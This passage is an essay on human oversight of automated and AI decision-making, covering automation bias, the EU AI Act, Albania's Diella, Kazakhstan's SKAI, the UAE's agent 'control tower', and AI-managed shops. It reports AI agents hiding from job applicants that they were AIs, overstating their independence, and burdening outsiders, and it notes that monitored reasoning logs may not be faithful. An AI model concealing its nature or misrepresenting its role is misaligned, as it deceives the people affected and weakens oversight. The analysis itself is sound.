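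Advice from a machine can also make people's decisions worse without making them obey it outright. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people anchored on the score. It also cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. So deference varies even among people who use the same machine, and it may fade with experience.

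There is also evidence that much of the research exaggerates the problem. The 2025 *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In five of the nine, the participants came from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. They had no stake or expertise in the questions they were asked, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in studies of that sort that did find it.

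This is reassuring for a hospital that asks an experienced radiologist to check an AI system's reading of a scan, but less so for mass administration. When Robodebt's website failed, the department had to bring in many people on short-term contracts to deal with enquiries. Reviewers hired in the same way may not do as well as specialists.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before they see it. But a reviewer who decides first has to do the whole job herself, which uses up much of the time the machine was meant to save. An AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A false Robodebt debt was often easy to check, because dated payslips would have shown that the person had no income in the fortnights in question. But the officer needed the payslips, and the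 scheme left recipients to find them.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with help from an AI that is usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them meaningful assistance is far from simple. In one respect, an AI that is right most of the time is harder to supervise than a bad one, because reviewers have more good reasons to agree with it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

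The European Union has put several of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. The companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate to the case, the overseers must be able to:

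- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

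The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The override and the stop button give an overseer causal power, and the requirements about understanding give her epistemic access. Self-control is covered less fully, and the list can't make anyone want to use the stop button. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard if people leave mistakes uncorrected because correcting them is a nuisance. An agency could teach every reviewer about the bias and still give each one a thousand files a day, although it would then be hard to call the oversight effective, which the article requires it to be.

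These duties don't apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. Systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how companies should comply.

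Article 14 of the EU's AI Act probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt in the EU. The Act counts AI systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its preamble says that the definition of AI shouldn't include systems that merely carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. Other laws might help, including the EU's data protection rules, which give people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

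AI agents present the opposite difficulty, because they do more than the usual models of oversight allow for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists three such models, in which a person approves each decision, monitors the system and steps in when something unusual happens, or sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. It notes that all three assume the system hands its output to a human. An agent that can send letters and seize refunds may do so before anyone reads its decision.

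### Overseeing the agency

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and objected to their assumption that people can do the overseeing. If people can't, the policies fail to help, and they do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors shift blame for the damage to the officer who signed the form.

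Green would rather regulate the institution that wants to use an algorithm than rely on the individual who checks its output. Robodebt is a strong case for this approach because the decisive mistake was adopting income averaging at all. If the government had been required to show in advance that averaging matched people's real fortnightly earnings, the problem would have come to light before the first letter went out, whereas reviewers would have had to find it again in every file.

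Australia had institutions meant to oversee the department, but Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of a misleading proposal, and the Ombudsman cleared it with considerable input from the department's own employees. Institutions need knowledge and independence as much as individual reviewers do.

Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address this. The Commission asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and said agencies should make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It wanted the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-level decisions, so that an agency could not keep losing the same argument without the public knowing. It also recommended that department heads have a legal duty to make sure their staff help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

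## Governments that give offices and services to AI: Albania, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as a minister. In the same month, an AI system called SKAI joined the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund as a voting member. In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would take on half of the federal government's work within two years, though it has given its AI systems no such titles.

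An official title or a government target doesn't show how much power a machine has been given. That depends on what the machine decides, who can overrule it and who is responsible for its mistakes. If these machines really governed, they would be strong evidence for the first step of the argument, that societies hand more and more decisions to machines.

### A minister without a ministry

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's online portal, e-Albania. The government says it had handled 972,000 interactions by that September, according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Rama then assigned it to oversee all public procurement, which covers everything the state buys from private companies. He said Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from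 corruption", as Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

Albania had a corruption problem when Rama made the announcement. Several former ministers were in prison or on trial, and the country hopes to join the European Union by 2030. On 18 September the government showed parliament a recorded speech in which the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, spoke of decisions free of prejudice and favouritism. Opposition members banged their fists and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

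A year later, Diella had no staff, building or budget of its own. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the investigative network BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just drafted its technical specifications. A system at that stage can hardly have awarded a contract, and there is no public sign that Diella has. In procurement, it doesn't seem to have reached even the lowest degree of machine leadership, where a machine advises and an officer chooses.

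In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which will handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. He also said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of a tender by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. If the government keeps this promise, it will be an improvement, because losing bidders know the business and have good reason to look for mistakes.

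### The people behind the avatar

The National Agency for the Information Society, or AKSHI, developed and runs Diella, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2025 AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, as Tirana Times reported in *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The group allegedly used threats and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors also accuse three businessmen of helping with false invoices and sham bids. By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. They had charged both officials and two owners of technology companies, but had not yet indicted anyone.

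In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, the journalist Katerina Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. According to IntelliNews, Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and a month later ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used the platform itself for fraud.

But if the allegations are true, an incorruptible judge of bids wouldn't stop this kind of corruption. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest firm would build a road for €8 million, but a gang threatens its owner, so it doesn't bid. Three other firms bid €10 million, €10.4 million and €10.9 million, and the two higher bids are only for show. A machine that scores these bids perfectly and takes no bribes will still give the contract to the €10 million bidder, which is the firm the gang chose. The state loses €2 million,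 and the records show no sign of wrongdoing.

An official could get the same result by writing the specification so that only one firm qualifies. In both cases, a person chooses the winner before the AI evaluates any bids. Even if the AI works exactly as promised, its reputation for honesty can help hide that person's power.

An honest evaluator would still be useful because it would stop officials from changing scores for cash. Software that compared thousands of tenders might also detect that the same two bidders kept losing. Somebody would have to investigate them, though, and that person could be bribed or threatened. The digital expert Ilir Kristaqi told the news agency EFE that an AI is only as reliable as the people who manage it. He regards Diella as an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name.

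Albania's virtual minister has the face of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor, who found out while watching the presentation of the new cabinet at home. By her account, she had signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year, and nobody told her they would also be used for a minister. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that she sued for €1 million in damages and asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until it ruled. The government says her claim has no basis.

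Bisha couldn't sue Diella, so she sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company that helped to produce the avatar. A bidder who wanted to know who was responsible for Diella could start with those four defendants.

### Whether Diella is a minister in law

Two presidential decrees of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", Diella. They didn't settle who would answer for it if Diella mishandled a particular tender, and according to ABC Color, nobody ever named a person legally responsible for its decisions. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of the decrees.

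Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the challenge to Diella on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. The court added that technology can't create, extend or transfer powers that the constitution and the law give to officials. Officials remain responsible for what happens when they use AI and can't blame the technology. Public bodies must also provide human oversight and be able to suspend a system if its data may have been compromised, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

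Albania's AI minister, Diella, isn't legally a minister, which is good news for anyone who wants people to stay in charge. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court held that the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to Diella, because it isn't a person. The court also held that the members of parliament weren't entitled to bring a dispute about constitutional powers, so it never decided their case on its merits. A government can thus present a machine to the public as a minister, and because no minister has legally been appointed, the opposition will struggle to challenge the appointment.

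Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026).

The ruling will matter most if Diella or Gjoni starts to rank bids. The official with the legal power to award the contract will then answer for the result. She can act as a check if she has time to read the bids and is free to reject the ranking. But if her superiors expect her to sign whatever the machine produces, she will take the blame for a decision she didn't make, as Green warned. When Rama announced the appointment, one Facebook user predicted the reverse: "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." After the ruling, that excuse shouldn't work in court, but politicians can still offer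 it to voters.

### One vote in eight at Kazakhstan's wealth fund

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in companies that produce oil and gas and run the electricity grid. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. In October 2025 the fund presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a voting "digital independent member" of the board. The head of the fund's management called this a quantum leap in its announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), and said that technology and people were starting to make decisions together.

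SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM. The fund gave it the board's documents from 2008 onward, along with internal and external regulations. It is supposed to forecast risks and produce recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

According to that official account, SKAI reported at its first meeting how much the fund's companies had bought from Kazakh producers. The total was 721 billion tenge in nine months, up from 411 billion in the same period of the previous year, and SKAI forecast that purchases would comfortably exceed the annual plan. A human analyst could have produced the same figures with a spreadsheet. The figures were also welcome, since the prime minister stressed the importance of supporting domestic producers at the same meeting.

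Little is public about how SKAI votes. In January 2026 Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven questions to decide, which makes 18 to 42 votes. SKAI voted in favour on almost all of them, as did the other members, BAQ.KZ reported in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). Ospanov didn't mention any vote in which SKAI had changed the outcome. It could rarely do so, because on a board of eight where everyone votes, one member's vote changes the outcome only if the other seven split four to three.

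Such a record doesn't show whether SKAI's judgement is good. The proposals may all have been sound, or the system may have learned from 17 years of documents that this board approves the proposals it receives. The fund could test this by giving SKAI past proposals that turned out badly and seeing whether it objects, provided the outcomes weren't in its training material.

The other board members can outvote SKAI, and the government can remove it because, as sole shareholder, it chooses the board. It is harder to establish that SKAI is independent of the fund's managers, whom the board is supposed to oversee. Those managers are developing a wider set of AI tools that includes SKAI, and it runs on the servers of Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the language model. SKAI therefore lacks the independence expected of a human director,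 since the managers can choose what it reads and the ministry can replace its model.

The fund seems to have stopped calling SKAI "independent". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its report on 2025, names four independent directors among the eight members and lists SKAI only as a member.

SKAI may not legally be a member either. Kazakhstan's financial regulator said in January 2026 that only a natural person can sit on the board of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the company. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal responsibility. The regulator was replying to an association of minority shareholders, which published the reply, as TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The fund's report on 2025 still lists SKAI. The same page names a director who joined on 24 April 2026, so the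 fund must have completed it more than three months after the regulator's reply became public.

A machine with a seat on the board can make seven human directors a little less accountable, even if it has no power of its own. If the board approves a $500 million pipeline that turns out to be unnecessary, shareholders can ask each human director why he voted for it, and he may reply that SKAI's analysis supported the project. SKAI has no job, money or reputation to lose. If the directors had relied on a consultant instead, they could at least sue the consultant.

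Kazakhstan still holds people accountable for the fund's performance. The fund got a new head, Zhenis Kassymbek, on 1 December 2026 (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). President Tokayev also ordered a reform of the fund and a review of its management by 31 March 2027, with an emphasis on adopting AI, according to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*.

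### Half a government on AI agents

Diella and SKAI have grand titles but decide little. In the UAE, some AI agents without titles already complete transactions. When the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the national plan in April 2026, he said that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes AI as an "executive partner" that can carry out a series of actions without human intervention.

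The officials in charge had not worked out the details. About three weeks later, the minister leading the project reported that his team was identifying the requirements and mechanisms it would need to reach the 50% target, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents in strategy, policy and the assessment of government performance. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gives the workshop's slogan as "Human leads, AI enables", a much more modest aim than autonomous decision-making.

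In late November the Cabinet approved a full strategy. Its aims include cutting the time needed to complete government operations and develop strategies by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%, as Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap*. Chin and colleagues warn of the danger of AI choosing a government's goals. An agent that drafts a strategy for ministers to debate isn't doing that, but ministers may debate the draft less if they have to finish in half the time.

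At present the agents do much more modest work. In July the emirate of Ajman completed what it called the country's first renewal of a trade licence by agentic AI. The system notifies a business that its licence is about to expire and directs the owner to an assistant in an app, which gets the tenancy contract renewed if necessary and then renews the licence. Abu Dhabi's services platform, TAMM, renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes both services and adds that others are still in development.

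These agents work at the highest degree of machine leadership, since no one has to review a renewal unless something goes wrong. But a renewal requires little judgment if the fee is paid and the papers are in order. Both examples come from individual emirates, whereas the 50% target applies to the federal government, which has launched its first agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support.

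The percentage of services that use AI is a poor measure of how much power has moved to machines. Dubai's electricity and water company announced that it had turned 16 of its 21 services, or 76%, into AI-enhanced autonomous ones in less than 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 relied on the same framework for reconciling payments. In the Computer Weekly article *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, says the national target is achievable if it means services that AI assists or enables, especially simple ones with many users. He is much more doubtful about fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The government could therefore meet its target while people still made nearly all the difficult decisions.

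### The UAE's rules on oversight

In October 2026, six months after the announcement, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave the fullest public account of how people will supervise the agents. He described a "control tower" to which every federal AI agent must connect. It logs each agent's actions and reasoning, and both people and AI systems audit the logs to make sure that no agent exceeds its authority. He compared the permission system to a bank's, where one employee enters a payment and another must approve it. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports his remarks.

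Al Olama also said that the government had assessed the risks of all its services before it settled on 50%. It found about 70% of them suitable for some use of AI and won't consider the other 30% for now, because a mistake would be too serious. He called anything that affects a person's livelihood a "red line". If an agent harms a citizen, he said, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

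This is more than Albania had when it appointed Diella. An agent outside the control tower would be easy to spot, and a log covering every agent could reveal a pattern that no single office would notice. Such a log would have made the Robodebt inquiry much easier.

However, a log can help prevent a bad decision only if somebody reads it in time, and the earlier calculation about a benefits office with five reviewers applies here too. If AI systems do most of the auditing, they may share the blind spots of the agents they audit, particularly if the same companies built both. An agent's written reasoning may also not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

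The red line is also hard to draw. Renewing licences seems routine, but a shopkeeper can't trade without one, so an agent that wrongly refuses a renewal affects her livelihood. A tax audit can ruin a small firm. The government could let agents approve applications but never refuse them, and send every doubtful case to an official. Automatic approval wouldn't harm the shopkeeper, and an official would have to answer for any refusal.

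She would also need to know where to appeal. Neither the April announcement nor Al Olama's remarks set out how a resident can contest an agent's decision, or how soon a person would review it. She may still be able to use the ordinary complaints offices and courts, but they would have to handle mistakes made at machine speed. Although an institution is responsible, she needs to find someone there who can reverse the decision.

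Appeals matter even more in the UAE because it is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and residents can't vote the government out. Its rulers ordered the programme and can presumably end it, so they haven't lost control to the agents. If the agents work well, the rulers may gain control over their own officials, who will have fewer chances to delay an order, bend a rule or quietly object. That could make the government faster and less corrupt, but could also remove people who sometimes protect residents from a bad order.

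### Targets that reward speed

The UAE's plan also gives ministers and directors general a personal interest in handing work to AI, whether or not a particular service is ready. For the two years of the programme, the government will assess them, and whole institutions, on their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing the new standards and mastery of AI tools.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a ministry runs 20 services and has 24 months to convert half of them. It has one team, which needs two months to put an agent in charge of a service. To do the job properly, the team needs two more months for each service, in which it tests the agent on old cases, trains people to review its decisions and sets up an appeals desk. If the team does all this, it will convert

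24 ÷ 4 = 6 services, or 30%,

and miss the target. If it leaves out the checks, it will convert

24 ÷ 2 = 12 services, or 60%,

and the minister will look like a success. The team may intend to add the checks later, but by then the staff who used to do the work may have moved to other jobs, and nobody will have measured how often they got it wrong.

The minister in this example must meet a target that counts conversions but not appeals. Kazakhstan's fund has similar targets. In January 2026 its management planned for AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, and required every company in the group to use AI to raise its operating profit by 5% that year, according to Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ*. A manager at one of these companies can meet the 70% target by asking an AI system for an opinion before every meeting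 and then ignoring it. But if she is worried about her performance review, she may find it safer to follow the AI's advice than to explain why she didn't.

The UAE may do better than the invented ministry because its plan provides for a gradual rollout, continuous assessment of its effects, and training for more than 80,000 federal employees. The plan also aims to make output more accurate, which could help because a ministry must count its errors to show improvement. Ministers also know that a scandal would embarrass them more than a missed target. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed the plan as a hazard in April 2026 because no harm had yet occurred, according to *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), although an AI system wrote that assessment.

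The government could remove much of the pressure by counting a service towards the 50% only once the ministry had published how to appeal, how many people had done so and how often they had won. Without a rule like this, ministries may come under pressure before the April 2028 deadline to convert the services that Al Olama has excluded. His figure of 70% is an average over the whole government. A ministry that mainly issues permits may easily find enough safe services to convert, but one that mainly decides who gets benefits may not. If that ministry has to reach 50% on its own, it will have to miss the target or start converting the services where mistakes do the most harm.

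## A shop and a café managed by AI agents

An AI agent called Luna has managed a shop in San Francisco and its employees since April 2026. This gives it more to do than Diella, which has no staff, or SKAI, which has one vote in eight. Another agent, Mona, has managed a café in Stockholm since the same month. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents with real money, set up both businesses. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded it in 2023. A manager can make an employee's life miserable, so even a small shop can show something about what it is like to be under a machine's power.

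### How Luna set up the shop

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The company told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. According to Claw Times, Luna initially ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a Google model for its voice. It uses the internet, email, a phone line, the credit card and the shop's security cameras. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and its own merchandise.

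Luna advertised for staff on the jobs website Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It initially hired two people. One, Felix Johnson, told NBC News that he had been wary because Indeed has many AI scams, and that the interview left him impressed and "a little jarred".

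The job advertisement didn't mention that the manager was an AI. According to Metodo Viral, which cites the lab's blog, Luna explained that disclosing this would confuse candidates and probably scare them off. It did tell candidates who asked. When one remarked that he couldn't see its face, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Claw Times reports that Luna hired both employees without telling them it was an AI. Applicants are most free to refuse a boss before they take the job, and the omission made it harder for them to do so.

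Luna also made ordinary management mistakes. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for the busy weekend, as bzh.life reports, citing Bloomberg. It changed the staff handbook after seeing on camera that an employee was looking at a phone during a quiet hour. It paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired, according to Success. With so few employees, the gap doesn't prove sex discrimination, but a human manager would have to explain it.

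Luna exaggerated its independence as well. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, it wrote that any failure would be its own, "not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". The engineers did sometimes intervene, most obviously when an employee lost his job.

### Seventeen late arrivals

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, the first such case it knew of. Most of the details come from the lab's own blog post and published logs.

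Luna had written an attendance policy that allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and shorter hours or dismissal for further lateness. It then lost track of the policy. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when nobody else was working. Luna kept excusing him. The lab eventually told it to search its memory for the handbook.

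Luna found the handbook and recommended a verbal warning, because it saw no earlier formal step on file. Andon Labs then told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and Luna recommended dismissal instead, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, remarks that the humans seem to have led Luna to the decision. This is fair, since they reminded it of the rule, asked whether the employee was still a good fit, and supplied the fact that changed its decision. Luna had the highest degree of machine leadership when choosing candles, which it could order without anyone's approval, but it only advised on the dismissal. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-written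 entry in a database of AI incidents, nonetheless says simply that the AI fired the employee.

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the person much sooner, and that the experiment hadn't shown AI to be more ruthless. But Luna was lenient partly because it had forgotten its own rules, and an employee who hears "no problem at all" when he is late can't easily tell that he is about to lose his job. The leniency may not last. Petersson told the magazine Inc., as Barmann reports, that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuing goals.

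Switching to a newer model didn't immediately fix Luna's passivity. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said he would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". It was much quicker to hire, and to replace the dismissed employee it recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview.

### Mona's eggs and gloves

The Stockholm café is managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini model, and had a budget of just over $21,000. Andon Labs told Mona to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas, and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* Mona also interviewed the applicants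 by phone and chose whom to hire. The baristas make the coffee and get their instructions through the messaging service Slack.

Mona was much worse at routine orders. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The programmer Willison (2026) quotes these details from the lab's post.

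Mona's bread orders did more damage. On some days it ordered too much, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona loses track of old orders when they drop out of this window.

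According to InternetUA, Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, and warned one of them about an event for 150 people that nobody had planned. Still, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Dagens PS that Mona was a surprisingly good boss (*Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*). He said he could speak his mind and add his own items to the menu, and that the job was much nicer than those at other cafés where he had worked.

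People outside the café had less say. Mona applied to the police for the outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When it made a mistake in an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison thinks it's unethical to take up the time of people who haven't agreed to join an experiment, and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. That would be easy in a café with a few suppliers but much harder in a company that sends thousands of messages a day, because reviewers would have too many to check, like the five who couldn't check 10,000 benefit decisions.

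### Neither business makes money

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop's bank balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which cites Time. Rent for those months comes to $37,500, only $1,314 less than the fall. Either sales covered nearly all the other costs, including wages and stock, or, more likely, the balance leaves some of them out.

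By May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the spending was on setup. Its finances hadn't recovered by November. Most days it logged fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded its revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

Some of this may be due to the businesses rather than the managers. Many shops and cafés with human owners lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs didn't run a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that competition will soon force other shopkeepers to hand over their shops to agents like these.

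### What Andon Labs kept for itself

People at the lab still make some decisions about the businesses. Petersson described the businesses at a conference as having no human decision-makers, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, but this is an exaggeration. The lab formally employs everyone who works in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab sort out the employee's pay. They also approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and Petersson says the lab would overrule any illegal or unethical decision.

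The lab also signed the leases. It chooses which model each agent runs on and, as the owner, can take away the credit card or close the business. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Dividing the blame might be complicated, but the lab is a legal person that an injured customer, a landlord or a supplier can pursue.

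Public authorities are another check. Petersson said that the café had attracted the attention of Sweden's labour inspectors and passed their inspection. Mona's messages at night suggest that an employer can pass an inspection and still fall short of good practice.

Andon Labs summed up its protections in the sentence "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now."

### Whether the employees were dominated

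On Pettit's theory, a pleasant boss with unchecked power still dominates the staff. Luna's patience with a late employee and Grzelczak's good opinion of Mona therefore do not prove that the two agents' staff were free of domination.

The agents did have some power of this kind. Luna could change shifts, watch people on camera and rewrite the handbook, and Mona could interrupt a barista's evening. But the staff could resist. When Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew the approval, the employee bought the snacks anyway. The "Hall of Shame" also suggests that the staff didn't live in fear of their manager. The agents had a good deal of control over the working day but little over anything the staff couldn't do without. Neither agent could dock someone's guaranteed pay, and Luna couldn't dismiss anyone unless the lab agreed.

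Andon Labs is a more plausible candidate for a dominating power because it can dismiss people. California law generally lets an employer do so without giving a reason, while Swedish law is stricter after a probationary period. But Andon Labs has only the power of an ordinary employer, which courts, inspectors and other employers limit.

Other employers matter because they let people leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop assistant earns $20 an hour for 35 hours a week, or $700. If she can find a similar job in three weeks, quitting costs her

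3 × 700 = $2,100,

and she will probably leave if the manager makes the job worse than that. If the search takes a year, quitting costs her $36,400, and she will put up with much more. If no other employer exists, she has to put up with nearly anything, unless she has savings or the state supports her. The manager's abilities are the same in all three cases.

Suppose the law let Luna own the shop. Nobody at a lab would review a dismissal, guarantee the pay or replace Luna with a better model. The shop assistant could still complain to an inspector, sue the business and look for other work, so she would be in roughly the position of someone with a bad human boss. If instead the lab kept the shop but was the only employer in the country, she would be at the mercy of the people who ran the lab. A machine would clearly dominate her only if nobody, including a court or inspector, could overrule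 its decisions about her job, and she couldn't get another one.

Having many employers to choose from might not protect her either. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal on seven leading models and said that most would have made the same decision as Luna, though that may only show that the decision was reasonable. But if hundreds of firms used a few similar models to manage staff, somebody whom one model wrongly rated unreliable might get the same rating everywhere, in which case changing employers would not help.

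### How much two small businesses can show

Both businesses have a handful of staff, and their agents' mistakes were easy to see. A barista can tell without any training in AI that a café without a stove can't boil 120 eggs. People could oversee these agents because they knew more than the agents about everyday matters such as food and lateness. A much more capable AI manager might give people fewer reasons to object, but they might also be less likely to notice when they should object.

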